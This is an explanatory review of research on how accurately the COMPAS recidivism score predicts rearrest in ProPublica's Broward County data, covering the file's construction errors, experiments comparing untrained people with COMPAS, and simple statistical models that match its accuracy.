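# How accurate is COMPAS? Research on ProPublica's data after "Machine Bias"

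## The COMPAS score, the Broward County data and the measures of accuracy

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that criminal justice agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, first developed it in 1998 and keeps the details of its calculations private. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores and later arrests of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have since used those records to study how well the score predicts rearrest and what it depends on.

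Agencies use COMPAS at several points in a case. equivant's *Let’s Connect the Dots* lists its use in decisions about the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. In an example from Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a pretrial office uses only the scales for failure to appear in court, and a probation office uses the recidivism and violence scales to sort its caseload. Broward County gave each pretrial defendant scores for all three risks and, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

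COMPAS is still in use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its fiscal year 2025 report that it uses COMPAS from intake onward to assess each person's risk of reoffending, and that the assessments affect programme enrolment and supervision. The company equivant still markets the Northpointe Suite, which includes COMPAS, to probation and parole offices, jails and pretrial services.

### From questionnaire to decile

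COMPAS starts from a questionnaire. Räz (2022), in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, counts 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. How many of the 137 count toward the recidivism score is disputed. The software calculates a raw score as a weighted sum of the relevant answers. Raw scores for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 among the 7,381 offenders in Northpointe's composite norm group, the comparison population for the scores.

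A raw score such as −0.3 is hard for a judge to interpret, so the software converts it into a decile score from 1 to 10. Northpointe sorts the norm group by raw score and divides it into ten groups of roughly equal size, and a defendant gets the number of the group that matches his or her raw score. Deciles 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, decile 4 ends at a raw score of −0.40 and decile 7 at 0.20. A raw score of −0.5 therefore falls in decile 4 (low), −0.3 in decile 5 (medium) and 0.3 in decile 8 (high).

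A decile score ranks a defendant against a norm group and does not by itself give a probability. A score of 4 means that 60% of the norm group appears riskier than the defendant and 30% appears less risky. The agency chooses the norm group from eight that Northpointe divides by sex and setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a composite), so the same raw score can yield different deciles in different places. Northpointe cautions that if a norm group consisted of very violent offenders, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate a low risk.

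### The 2016 dispute

In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) charged that COMPAS was biased against Black people, citing a difference in its errors. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest in that period, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) recounts that Northpointe defended the score by looking at how often each label turned out wrong and by pointing out that overall accuracy was similar for the two groups. Theorists then showed that a score cannot in general satisfy all the popular definitions of fairness at once.

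That argument was about how the score's errors were divided between two groups, not whether the score predicts well. A score that predicts equally poorly for everyone could pass every test of equal treatment.

### What the Broward County file contains

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It discarded assessments made at parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. It then searched the county clerk's website for their criminal records up to 1 April 2016, matching on name and date of birth. ProPublica found that 3.75% of the matches in a random sample of 400 cases were wrong.

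Recidivism in these data means a new arrest within two years, the period Northpointe says the score is meant for. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date do not count. Some people who commit crimes are not arrested, and the police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the gap between rearrest and reoffending is therefore correlated with race, which even careful statistical analysis of the data cannot correct. They also note that the two-year window includes arrests after the original case had closed, when the person was no longer a pretrial defendant.

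ProPublica made further cuts to the 11,757 people before arriving at the file that most researchers download. Barenstein, an economist who examined how ProPublica had built the file, found that it had dropped the last 756 people on the list for no evident reason. It had also dropped 670 because it could not find the case behind the score, which left 10,331. A filter for two years of follow-up then reduced these to the 7,214 people in the "two-year" file. ProPublica also calculated ages as of April 2016, so every defendant appears at least a year older in the file than on the day of the assessment.

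### Ways to measure a prediction

Most of the measures in this literature come from a table of four counts. The counts below are invented, for 100 defendants.

| | Predicted: new arrest | Predicted: no new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| No new arrest | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people who had a new arrest, here 40%. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were correct, here 25 plus 40 out of 100, or 65%. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest for whom the prediction was wrong, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest for whom the prediction was wrong, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

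Predictive values instead measure how often each kind of prediction is correct. Of the 45 people predicted to have a new arrest, 25 had one, so the positive predictive value is 56%. Of the 55 predicted to have none, 40 had none, so the negative predictive value is 73%. Predictive values are easy to confuse with accuracy. ProPublica's statement that COMPAS "correctly predicted" recidivism 61% of the time, which Räz repeats, gives the positive predictive value. The accuracy in the same ProPublica table is about 65%.

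All of these require a cut-off, because COMPAS produces ten ranks and the table allows only two predictions. ProPublica counted deciles 5 to 10 as a prediction of a new arrest, citing Northpointe's guide, which describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies.

The AUC, or area under the curve, can be calculated without choosing a cut-off. Across all pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without, it is the share in which the person with the new arrest has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The invented table has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The prediction ranks 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them correctly and 15 × 20 = 300 incorrectly, and the other 1,100 are ties. The AUC is therefore (1,000 + 550) / 2,400, or about 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score with ten ranks produces fewer ties than a yes-or-no prediction, and usually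 a somewhat higher AUC.

A tool is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk should have a new arrest. A decile is only a rank, so testing its calibration first requires giving it an expected rearrest rate. The New York State agency DCJS did this for people on probation and found that expected and actual rates were close, with actual rates rising from 9.1% in decile 1 to 64.1% in decile 10. In Broward County, the same label corresponded to different rates for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

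### The missing cut-off date

In 2019 Barenstein reported a mistake in the two-year file. He found it by plotting how many people entered the file each week in 2013 and 2014, which apparently none of its many earlier users had done.

ProPublica's arrest records stop at 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 can have two full years of follow-up or belongs in a two-year file. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either been observed for two years or been arrested again within two years. For example, a defendant assessed in September 2014 stayed in the file if arrested again the following January, but was dropped if there was no new arrest by April 2016, about nineteen months after the assessment. As a result, all 998 people in the file who were assessed after 1 April 2014 are recidivists.

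The fuller file of 10,331 people includes 6,858 with no new arrest at any time, while the two-year file includes 3,743. The number with a new arrest is almost the same, at 3,473 in the fuller file and 3,471 in the two-year file.

Barenstein removes the 998 people from the data. Of the 6,216 who remain, 2,253 (36.2%) had a new arrest within two years, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had kept 44% more two-year recidivists than it should have. Other methods give similar rates. Moving the cut-off back to January 2014 gives 36.3%, and a survival analysis of the fuller file, which allows for unequal follow-up, gives 34%.

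The table compares the two files, treating deciles 5 to 10 as a prediction of a new arrest. The original file's accuracy and the last row are calculated from Barenstein's counts.

| Measure | Original file (7,214 people) | Corrected file (6,216 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
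| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of "no new arrest" for everyone | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The predictive values change because they depend on the proportion of recidivists in the data. The false positive rate cannot change, because it involves only people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but the 998 recidivists the correction removes had nearly the same scores as the others, with 62% in decile 5 or above compared with 63% of the rest. Accuracy hardly changes because COMPAS correctly classifies similar shares of people without a new arrest (68%) and people with one (63%), so the mix of the two groups has little effect on the average. The AUC is also essentially the same in both files.

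ProPublica's central finding also holds in the corrected file. The false positive rate is still 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rate is 28% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

### Predicting "no" for everyone

The last row of the table matters more than the stable accuracy figure above it, because it allows a comparison between COMPAS and simply predicting that nobody will be arrested again. In the original file, that prediction is right for 3,963 of 7,214 people, or 54.9%, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. In the corrected file, the same 3,963 people are 63.8% of the total, so the lead of COMPAS shrinks from about ten percentage points to about two.

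COMPAS is right about 130 more of the 6,216 people than a prediction of "no new arrest" for everyone. The difference comes from the people COMPAS rated medium or high, of whom 1,412 had a new arrest and 1,282 did not. By the same arithmetic on Barenstein's counts, COMPAS is less accurate than the blanket prediction for white defendants (68.9% against 69.8%) but more accurate for Black defendants (62.4% against 57.2%), whose rate of new arrest is higher.

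The score still has some value, because it separates defendants to a degree. In the corrected file, 52% of those rated medium or high had a new arrest, against 24% of those rated low. Predicting no new arrest for everyone misses all 2,253 people who had one and gives a court no way to tell defendants apart. Part of COMPAS's poor showing also comes from the cut-off. Barenstein estimates by eye that recidivists begin to outnumber non-recidivists only at a decile of about 6.9 in the corrected file, so counting every 5 and 6 as a predicted arrest lowers accuracy. Even so, the 65% accuracy should not be judged as if the alternative were a coin toss.

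Ranking measures avoid the problem, because a prediction that is the same for every defendant scores 0.5 whatever the base rate. ProPublica calculated concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for time to arrest, on more than 10,000 defendants without the faulty two-year filter, and got 0.636 for the three labels and 0.664 for the ten deciles. Northpointe had reported 0.68 in its own study, and the outcome studies in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* give AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 for various kinds of rearrest and return to prison. The guide calls values from 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate", which fairly describes the score in Broward County.

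## Experiments comparing untrained people with COMPAS

COMPAS's 65% accuracy is easier to judge alongside people's accuracy on the same task. Dressel (2017), in *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments*, found no contemporary comparison of the two and made one for her undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, supervised by the computer scientist Hany Farid. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, concluded that COMPAS is "no more accurate or fair" than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

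### The 2018 experiment

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's two-year file and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave each person one set. Twenty people judged each defendant, for a total of 20,000 judgments.

The participants read a few sentences about each defendant, which gave the person's sex and age, the current charge and its severity (felony or misdemeanor), and the numbers of adult offences, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors on record. They then answered yes or no when asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. Although the question was about crime, an answer counted as right only if it matched the arrest record.

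After every answer, the participants saw whether they were right and their accuracy so far. They earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right, according to *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues. A second group of participants judged the same defendants, but with the defendant's race added to the description. Each defendant again received 20 judgments.

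### Individuals and majority votes

Bansak (2018) reanalysed the answers in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and reported that participants in the first wave were right 62% of the time on average, with a median of 64%. COMPAS was right for 65.2% of the same 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid also took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant. This vote was right 67.0% of the time when participants were not told the defendant's race and 66.5% when they were.

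The claim that COMPAS is "no more accurate" than untrained people fits their pooled votes but not their individual predictions. When participants weren't told defendants' race, the pooled vote was correct for 18 more defendants than COMPAS was. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues note in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) that this difference was not statistically significant. Dressel and Farid called individuals' accuracy "just barely" lower than that of COMPAS, but Holsinger and colleagues point out that this difference was significant. A bail hearing usually has one judge rather than 20, so the individual results are more relevant in practice.

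Individual scores ranged from 38% to 80%, which Bansak takes as a warning against relying on any single person. Much of the spread is probably due to chance. With only 50 cases, a person whose true accuracy is 62% will usually score between 48% and 76%. Among 400 such people, a few would score near 40% or above 80%.

The majority vote of 20 participants was right only 67% of the time because they tended to make the same mistakes. If 20 people were each right 62% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that on average 80% of the 20 people judging a defendant agreed, and that their answers depended mostly on the number of prior offences, followed by age. When someone with a long record is not arrested again, most participants misjudge that person, and adding more participants does not help.

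### Errors by race

The participants' mistakes followed the racial pattern that ProPublica had found in COMPAS. In Bansak's reanalysis, the pooled votes had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Tan and colleagues give results from which approximate rates follow:

| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
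|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes, race not shown | 45% | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| COMPAS | 39% | 31% | 26% | 40% |

These figures come from ten random test sets of 200 defendants each. Once divided by race and outcome, the sets are too small to show whether the participants or COMPAS had the wider gap.

The gap appeared even though these participants did not know anyone's race. Bansak notes that applying one cut-off to groups with different distributions of risk can produce such a gap. Showing the defendant's race changed little. Tan and colleagues estimate that it moved participants' ratings by about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, down for white defendants and up for others. Different people took part in the two waves, so this small shift may be partly due to chance.

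### Vote shares as probabilities

A majority vote treats 11 votes out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20. Bansak used the share of yes votes as a probability, so 15 votes out of 20 meant a 75% risk. He compared these shares with predictions from logistic regression and boosted trees, two statistical models that used the same seven facts about each defendant. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

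The vote shares were poorly calibrated. The participants were overconfident as a group, with many votes close to unanimous, and defendants with a higher share of yes votes were not always rearrested at a higher rate.

Bansak summarises the difference with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person is arrested again and 0.64 if not. The participants scored 0.240, and both models did better by more than the statistical uncertainty. Giving every defendant a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the vote shares were barely more useful as probabilities than a constant guess.

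The participants and the models were much closer in accuracy and AUC. The participants' pooled votes had an AUC of 0.709. When Bansak repeatedly drew new test sets of 1,000 defendants, the participants' accuracy and AUC fell within the models' range. When he kept the original 1,000 and varied the training data instead, they fell below the models' range. He describes this evidence in the models' favor as limited and perhaps inconclusive.

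Some of the overconfidence comes from the yes-or-no question. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, all 20 will answer yes and the vote share will be 100%. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities. He also tested statistical models in general, rather than COMPAS, whose deciles are ranks. His results favour a well-built model where a court needs an actual probability, but they do not show that COMPAS would provide one.

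### Feedback, information and base rates

Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the US federal courts, wrote that the experiment had "loaded the deck" by making the task too easy. The participants saw only facts that are known to predict rearrest, and the feedback taught them how to use those facts. A judge reads far more, some of it irrelevant, and rarely learns what a defendant did later. Holsinger and colleagues also doubted that the participants were untrained, because nobody had asked about their backgrounds and because the task's title, "Predicting Crime", might have attracted people who knew the subject.

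The company equivant welcomed the result, saying that "virtually equal predictive accuracy" added to the evidence that COMPAS predicts well (quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). But matching the participants' accuracy is evidence of this only if the participants predicted well themselves.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the critics' objections with 645 participants, who gave 32,250 answers. They asked for a probability on a 30-point scale instead of a yes or no, and paid participants according to their Brier scores. They then varied three things:

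- **Feedback.** They randomly assigned participants to learn the outcome after each answer or not.
- **Base rate.** They used four sets of cases. Two covered the original 1,000 Broward County defendants, with any new arrest (48%) or a new arrest for violence (11%) as the outcome. The other two came from agencies that used a different risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). One covered 311 people under correctional supervision, of whom 29% were rearrested, and the other 1,954 people on probation, of whom 9% went back to prison or jail.
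- **Information.** For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw a short description like those of 2018, and others a longer one covering ten risk factors such as employment and substance use.

The table gives accuracy for Broward County. For participants who received feedback, the figures cover only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn. The last row follows from the base rates.

| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
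|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |
| "No" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column replicates the 2018 result. It also shows that participants who received no feedback were only about two points less accurate, so feedback was not the main reason that people were about as accurate as COMPAS on these cases.

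When predicting violence, however, participants without feedback predicted far too many arrests, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them that the base rate was 11%. They were wrong 40% of the time. Even if they had missed all 11 violent arrests in every 100 people, they must have wrongly predicted violence for at least 29 of the other 89. Participants with feedback learned to predict violence less often.

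The 89% for COMPAS is no better than predicting "no" for everyone, so the ranking results are more informative. Without feedback, participants had lower AUCs than the LSI-R, and Lin and colleagues report similar results for COMPAS in Broward County. They averaged the AUCs of individual participants, so their participants' results did not benefit from pooling as the 2018 crowd's did.

Lin and colleagues also ranked people by predicted risk and counted how many of those who reoffended were in the riskier half. A random ranking would put 50% of them there. With the longer descriptions, the results were:

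| Ranking by | LSI-R cases, 29% base rate | LSI-R cases, 9% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 80% |

With the short descriptions, participants did about as well on this measure as the tools and models. The extra facts in the longer descriptions improved the statistical models' performance, but participants did about the same as before.

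The base rate matters for the 2018 experiment too, because Dressel and Farid sampled defendants from ProPublica's uncorrected file, which inflates the rate of new arrests. In a corrected sample, about 36% of defendants would have had a new arrest, instead of 48%. Participants who tend to overestimate risk would probably have been less accurate on the corrected sample, at least without feedback. Lin and colleagues reused the same 1,000 defendants, so their replication does not test this.

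### From online participants to judges

Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, published when the 2020 results came out. Farid said that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback "a little too literally", because judges, prosecutors and parole boards accumulate knowledge about people over many years. Dressel similarly said that Mechanical Turk workers, unlike the people who make these predictions in real life, may have no experience of criminal justice.

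They treat feedback as a substitute for professional experience. But people learn to predict from experience only if they find out whether they were right, and Lin and colleagues note that judges may never learn what happened to the people they sentenced or released. None of these experiments tested judges, so neither side has direct evidence on this point.

Dressel's other argument, which does not depend on feedback, is that courts should expect more from tools that can affect whether someone spends weeks in jail before trial. She put the accuracy of COMPAS at around 65% and that of the LSI-R at around 70%. Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the 2020 study, also warned against concluding that "algorithms are better than humans" and that the matter is closed.

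US federal rules of evidence require expert testimony to help the court. If laypeople predict as well as COMPAS, testimony based on such a tool may add nothing. Slobogin (2026) rejects that argument in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. He writes that the short descriptions and feedback "turned the humans into algorithms", and he cites Lin and colleagues as evidence that judges would do much worse on their own.

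Slobogin refers to 20 human subjects, but the wave had 400, with 20 judging each defendant. He also calls the longer descriptions "noisier" and infers that the noise in real cases would hurt judges' predictions. But every added detail was relevant to risk, and participants did about as well with the details as without them. Lin and colleagues leave the effect of irrelevant information to future studies.

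In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the participants' good performance in 2018 "likely an artefact of study design" and attribute it to the feedback participants received. Their explanation is too strong for the outcome Dressel and Farid studied, where people without feedback still reached 62%. It fits the results for violent arrests much better.

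Their review also covers comparisons with real judges, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The results are mixed. In a simulation of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine learning model reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% and detention by up to 41.9%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own. Neither study tested COMPAS.

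### Combining people and models

If people and software make different mistakes, combining their predictions might be more accurate than using either alone. Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS and the pooled votes were both right for 49% of the 1,000 defendants and both wrong for 19%. They disagreed on the other 32%, and each was right in about half of those cases. A method that always picked the correct prediction when they disagreed would therefore be right for 81% of defendants.

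Tan and colleagues could not find such a method. The defendants on whom COMPAS and the participants disagreed were similar to other defendants in age and prior record. The data therefore offered little basis for choosing between the two predictions. On these cases, their best combination had an AUC of 0.60. A model that used the votes and the defendants' features, but not COMPAS, reached 0.59.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tried a simpler method on the 20,000 answers from the first wave. One person and a logistic regression based only on age and the number of prior offences each make a prediction. If they agree, that prediction stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The method was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 44% fewer human judgments.

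The regression was even more accurate on its own. After allowing for chance, a typical participant agreed with it slightly more often than with another participant, so a second opinion from a person rarely corrected the model's mistakes. Berger and colleagues defend the method partly because at least one person approves every decision, though this safeguard somewhat reduced accuracy for these defendants.

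## Simple statistical models compared with COMPAS

Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with three statistical models they built from the Broward County data. Two used everything the participants had read about each defendant. The third used only age and the number of prior convictions, and it was as accurate as COMPAS.

### Three models and their errors

Dressel and Farid used all 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's two-year file for this comparison. They fitted each model to a random 80% of the defendants, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 1,000 such splits. A model can pick up quirks of the people it was fitted to, so testing it on those same people can overstate its accuracy.

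Two of the models were logistic regressions, one using all seven facts from the participants' descriptions and the other using only two. The third was a nonlinear support vector machine that also used all seven. Logistic regression adds up the separate effects of each fact, while the support vector machine can also capture combinations, such as a long record mattering more at age 20 than at 50.

| | Accuracy | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
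|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, two features | 66.8% | 45.6% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 46.1% |
| Regression, seven features | 66.6% | 42.9% | 25.3% | 24.2% | 47.3% |
| Nonlinear model, seven features | 65.2% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 39.6% | 56.6% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the four predictors. Each test set had about 1,440 people, so chance alone can shift an accuracy figure by roughly two percentage points either way. Neither the five extra features nor the more flexible model improved accuracy.

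None of the three models used race, but all of them wrongly predicted an arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was about 20 percentage points for the two-feature regression and 21 for COMPAS. Age and prior record are therefore enough to produce a gap of that size, without anything specific to COMPAS.

The models had one advantage over COMPAS because Dressel and Farid fitted and tested them in the same county, whereas Northpointe sells COMPAS to agencies across the country. A two-feature model built in Broward County might do worse elsewhere.

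### From age and record to a probability

With only two features, a logistic regression is simple enough to work out by hand. The weights below are invented to show the method and are not the ones Dressel and Farid estimated:

z = 1.0 − 0.05 × age + 0.15 × prior convictions

probability of a new arrest = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old each have two prior convictions. For the 23-year-old, z is 1.0 − 1.15 + 0.30 = 0.15, which gives a 54% probability of a new arrest. For the 50-year-old, z is 1.0 − 2.50 + 0.30 = −1.20, which gives 23%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model predicts a new arrest only for the younger defendant. One more conviction raises the risk as much as being three years younger, so the 50-year-old would need ten convictions in total to reach 50%.

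The error Barenstein found, a missing cut-off date, affects these probabilities more than it affects accuracy. A model fitted to the original file overestimates the probability of a new arrest. If the 998 wrongly included recidivists resemble the other recidivists, correcting the file would multiply everyone's predicted odds of a new arrest by 2,253/3,251, or about 0.69. The 23-year-old's probability would then fall from 54% to 45%, and the prediction would change to "no new arrest".

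### A list of three rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did without weights altogether. Their team included Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. They wanted to know whether a model that anyone could read would match COMPAS, and their method, CORELS, produced this list from ProPublica's data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
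2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The 23-year-old in the example above gets a "yes" from the second rule. The 50-year-old matches none of the first three rules and gets a "no".

There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and scores each by its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for length. For every unfinished list, it calculates the best score that any completed version could reach. If that score is worse than that of the best list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that could be built from it. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably the best possible. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS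 generally found this list in seconds and took about ten more minutes to complete the proof.

The proof covers only the training data and lists built from a fixed set of conditions, so accuracy on new people must be tested separately. Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested a list on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both the lists and COMPAS had higher false positive rates for Black defendants and also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

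Angelino and colleagues caution that such lists only predict and cannot set policy, partly because they don't account for the harm from each of the two kinds of error. This matters because the first rule predicts a new arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. A defendant can at least see that rule and object to it.

### equivant and the 137 questions

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that the seven-feature regression needs 130 fewer variables than COMPAS. The result was striking partly because the simple models used only two or seven features, against 137 for COMPAS. equivant disputed that figure first, and its *Official Response to Science Advances* calls it "highly misleading". According to the company, the risk score has six inputs, and most of the questionnaire measures needs, which agencies consider separately from risk.

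If equivant is right that COMPAS uses only six inputs to make its predictions, Dressel and Farid did not show that 130 pieces of information are useless for prediction, because COMPAS never used most of them for that purpose. Their main result would then be less surprising but no better for the company, since its six-input score still did no better than two facts from a court file. Outsiders can't confirm the number of inputs because the company keeps the calculation private.

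equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the two-feature model on the same sample, which would inflate its accuracy. The researchers had tested it on held-out defendants, and a model with two weights and a constant can overfit only slightly when it is fitted to thousands of people. equivant is right that there was no external validation, meaning a test on people from another place or period. The model may therefore be less accurate elsewhere or at other times, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison with COMPAS within Broward County.

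equivant also had a reason for welcoming the tie with the 20-person votes: pooling many judgments or models is known to improve predictions, so matching a crowd is a good sign. That reasoning does not extend to the two-feature regression, which pools nothing.

### The rejoinder in *Federal Probation*

Holsinger and colleagues, who say they have no ties to COMPAS or its maker, mostly criticize the human experiment. Their objections to the feedback and the short descriptions don't apply to the statistical models, which involved no participants. They also accuse Dressel and Farid of ignoring decades of studies in which statistical tools predicted better than people, and more recent studies in which probation officers who overrode a tool usually made its predictions worse. A regression on age and prior convictions is also a statistical tool, so these studies support it as much as they support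 COMPAS.

The two sides agree on the models' accuracy figures. Holsinger and colleagues write that the data do not show machine learning to be more accurate than COMPAS, and they dismiss differences of 0.02 in AUC as "minutiae". They add that established risk tools tend to be similar in content and accuracy. These points give an agency that only wants a prediction no reason to pay for COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid had suggested that COMPAS was no more accurate for including dynamic risk factors, which are circumstances that can change, such as employment, drug use and the company a person keeps. Holsinger and colleagues' better argument is that COMPAS collects many of these factors but counts relatively few in the risk score, so its accuracy can't show whether they help. They also cite studies of two other tools, in which people whose scores fell over time were less likely to be arrested again.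 A probation officer deciding what help to offer needs to know about a drug problem, which age and criminal record do not reveal. This is a reason to keep the longer questionnaire for planning supervision, but it isn't evidence that the COMPAS risk score predicts better than a model using only age and criminal record.

They also object to measuring bias by error rates. If a prediction of a new arrest is equally reliable for two groups, but one group is rearrested more often, the groups' false positive or false negative rates must differ. This affects how to read the columns by race in the table above, but not how to judge accuracy.

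### What equal accuracy leaves open

The more complicated models did not improve on the two-feature one. Farid told Route Fifty that the problem was that "there's no signal" to find, not a lack of sophistication. In Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel said the results cast doubt on "the entire effort of predicting recidivism". The same article mentions a separate review in which eight of nine programs failed to predict accurately.

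All three models used some or all of the same seven features, so their results suggest that no model limited to those features would be much more accurate in Broward County, at least for yes-or-no predictions. The results don't rule out improvement from other information. With the LSI-R cases, Lin and colleagues found that statistical models did improve when they had more risk factors.

Some later writing treats the 65% figure as a limit. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, write that COMPAS "reaches a performance ceiling of around 65%". The figure comes from one score in one county with one cut-off, so it is not a ceiling for COMPAS in other places or for prediction in general.

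Two models can be equally accurate and still flag different people. The two-feature regression misclassifies about 33% of defendants and COMPAS about 35%, so they could disagree about as few as 1.4% of defendants if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, or about 68% if their mistakes never overlap. The participants' pooled votes nearly matched COMPAS in accuracy but disagreed with it on almost a third of defendants.

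The nonlinear model's predictions must also differ from those of COMPAS for many individuals. The two are almost equally accurate, but the model's error rates imply that it predicted a new arrest for about 46% of Black defendants, compared with about 59% for COMPAS. The outcome of a bail decision could therefore depend on which tool is used.

Two models with the same accuracy at a single cut-off can also differ in how reliable their probabilities are. Bansak points out that a court choosing between release, supervised release and detention may want a different threshold for each. In his reanalysis, boosted trees gave slightly more reliable probabilities than logistic regression. A more complex model may therefore have some value even when its yes-or-no predictions are no better.

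### Predicting rearrest or predicting youth

Because these models rely so heavily on age, a high score might mean little more than that a defendant is young. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tested whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25, to find out if the score carries information about risk beyond age. Coston does not object to using age as an input.

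The test has three steps:

1. Use one group of defendants to convert each decile into two probabilities, one of rearrest within two years and one of being under 25.
2. For each defendant in a separate group, calculate the log loss of both probabilities. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less probability to what turned out to be true.
3. Subtract one loss from the other for each defendant, and test whether the loss for age is reliably larger than the loss for rearrest.

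The test assumes that COMPAS predicts youth at least as well as it predicts rearrest, and COMPAS passes only if the data clearly contradict this. It failed with a p-value close to 1, which means the test found no evidence in the score's favour. Coston got the same result for a logistic regression that used age, sex, criminal record and charge severity, so the problem is not specific to COMPAS. A parallel test with race in place of age narrowly missed a pass, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

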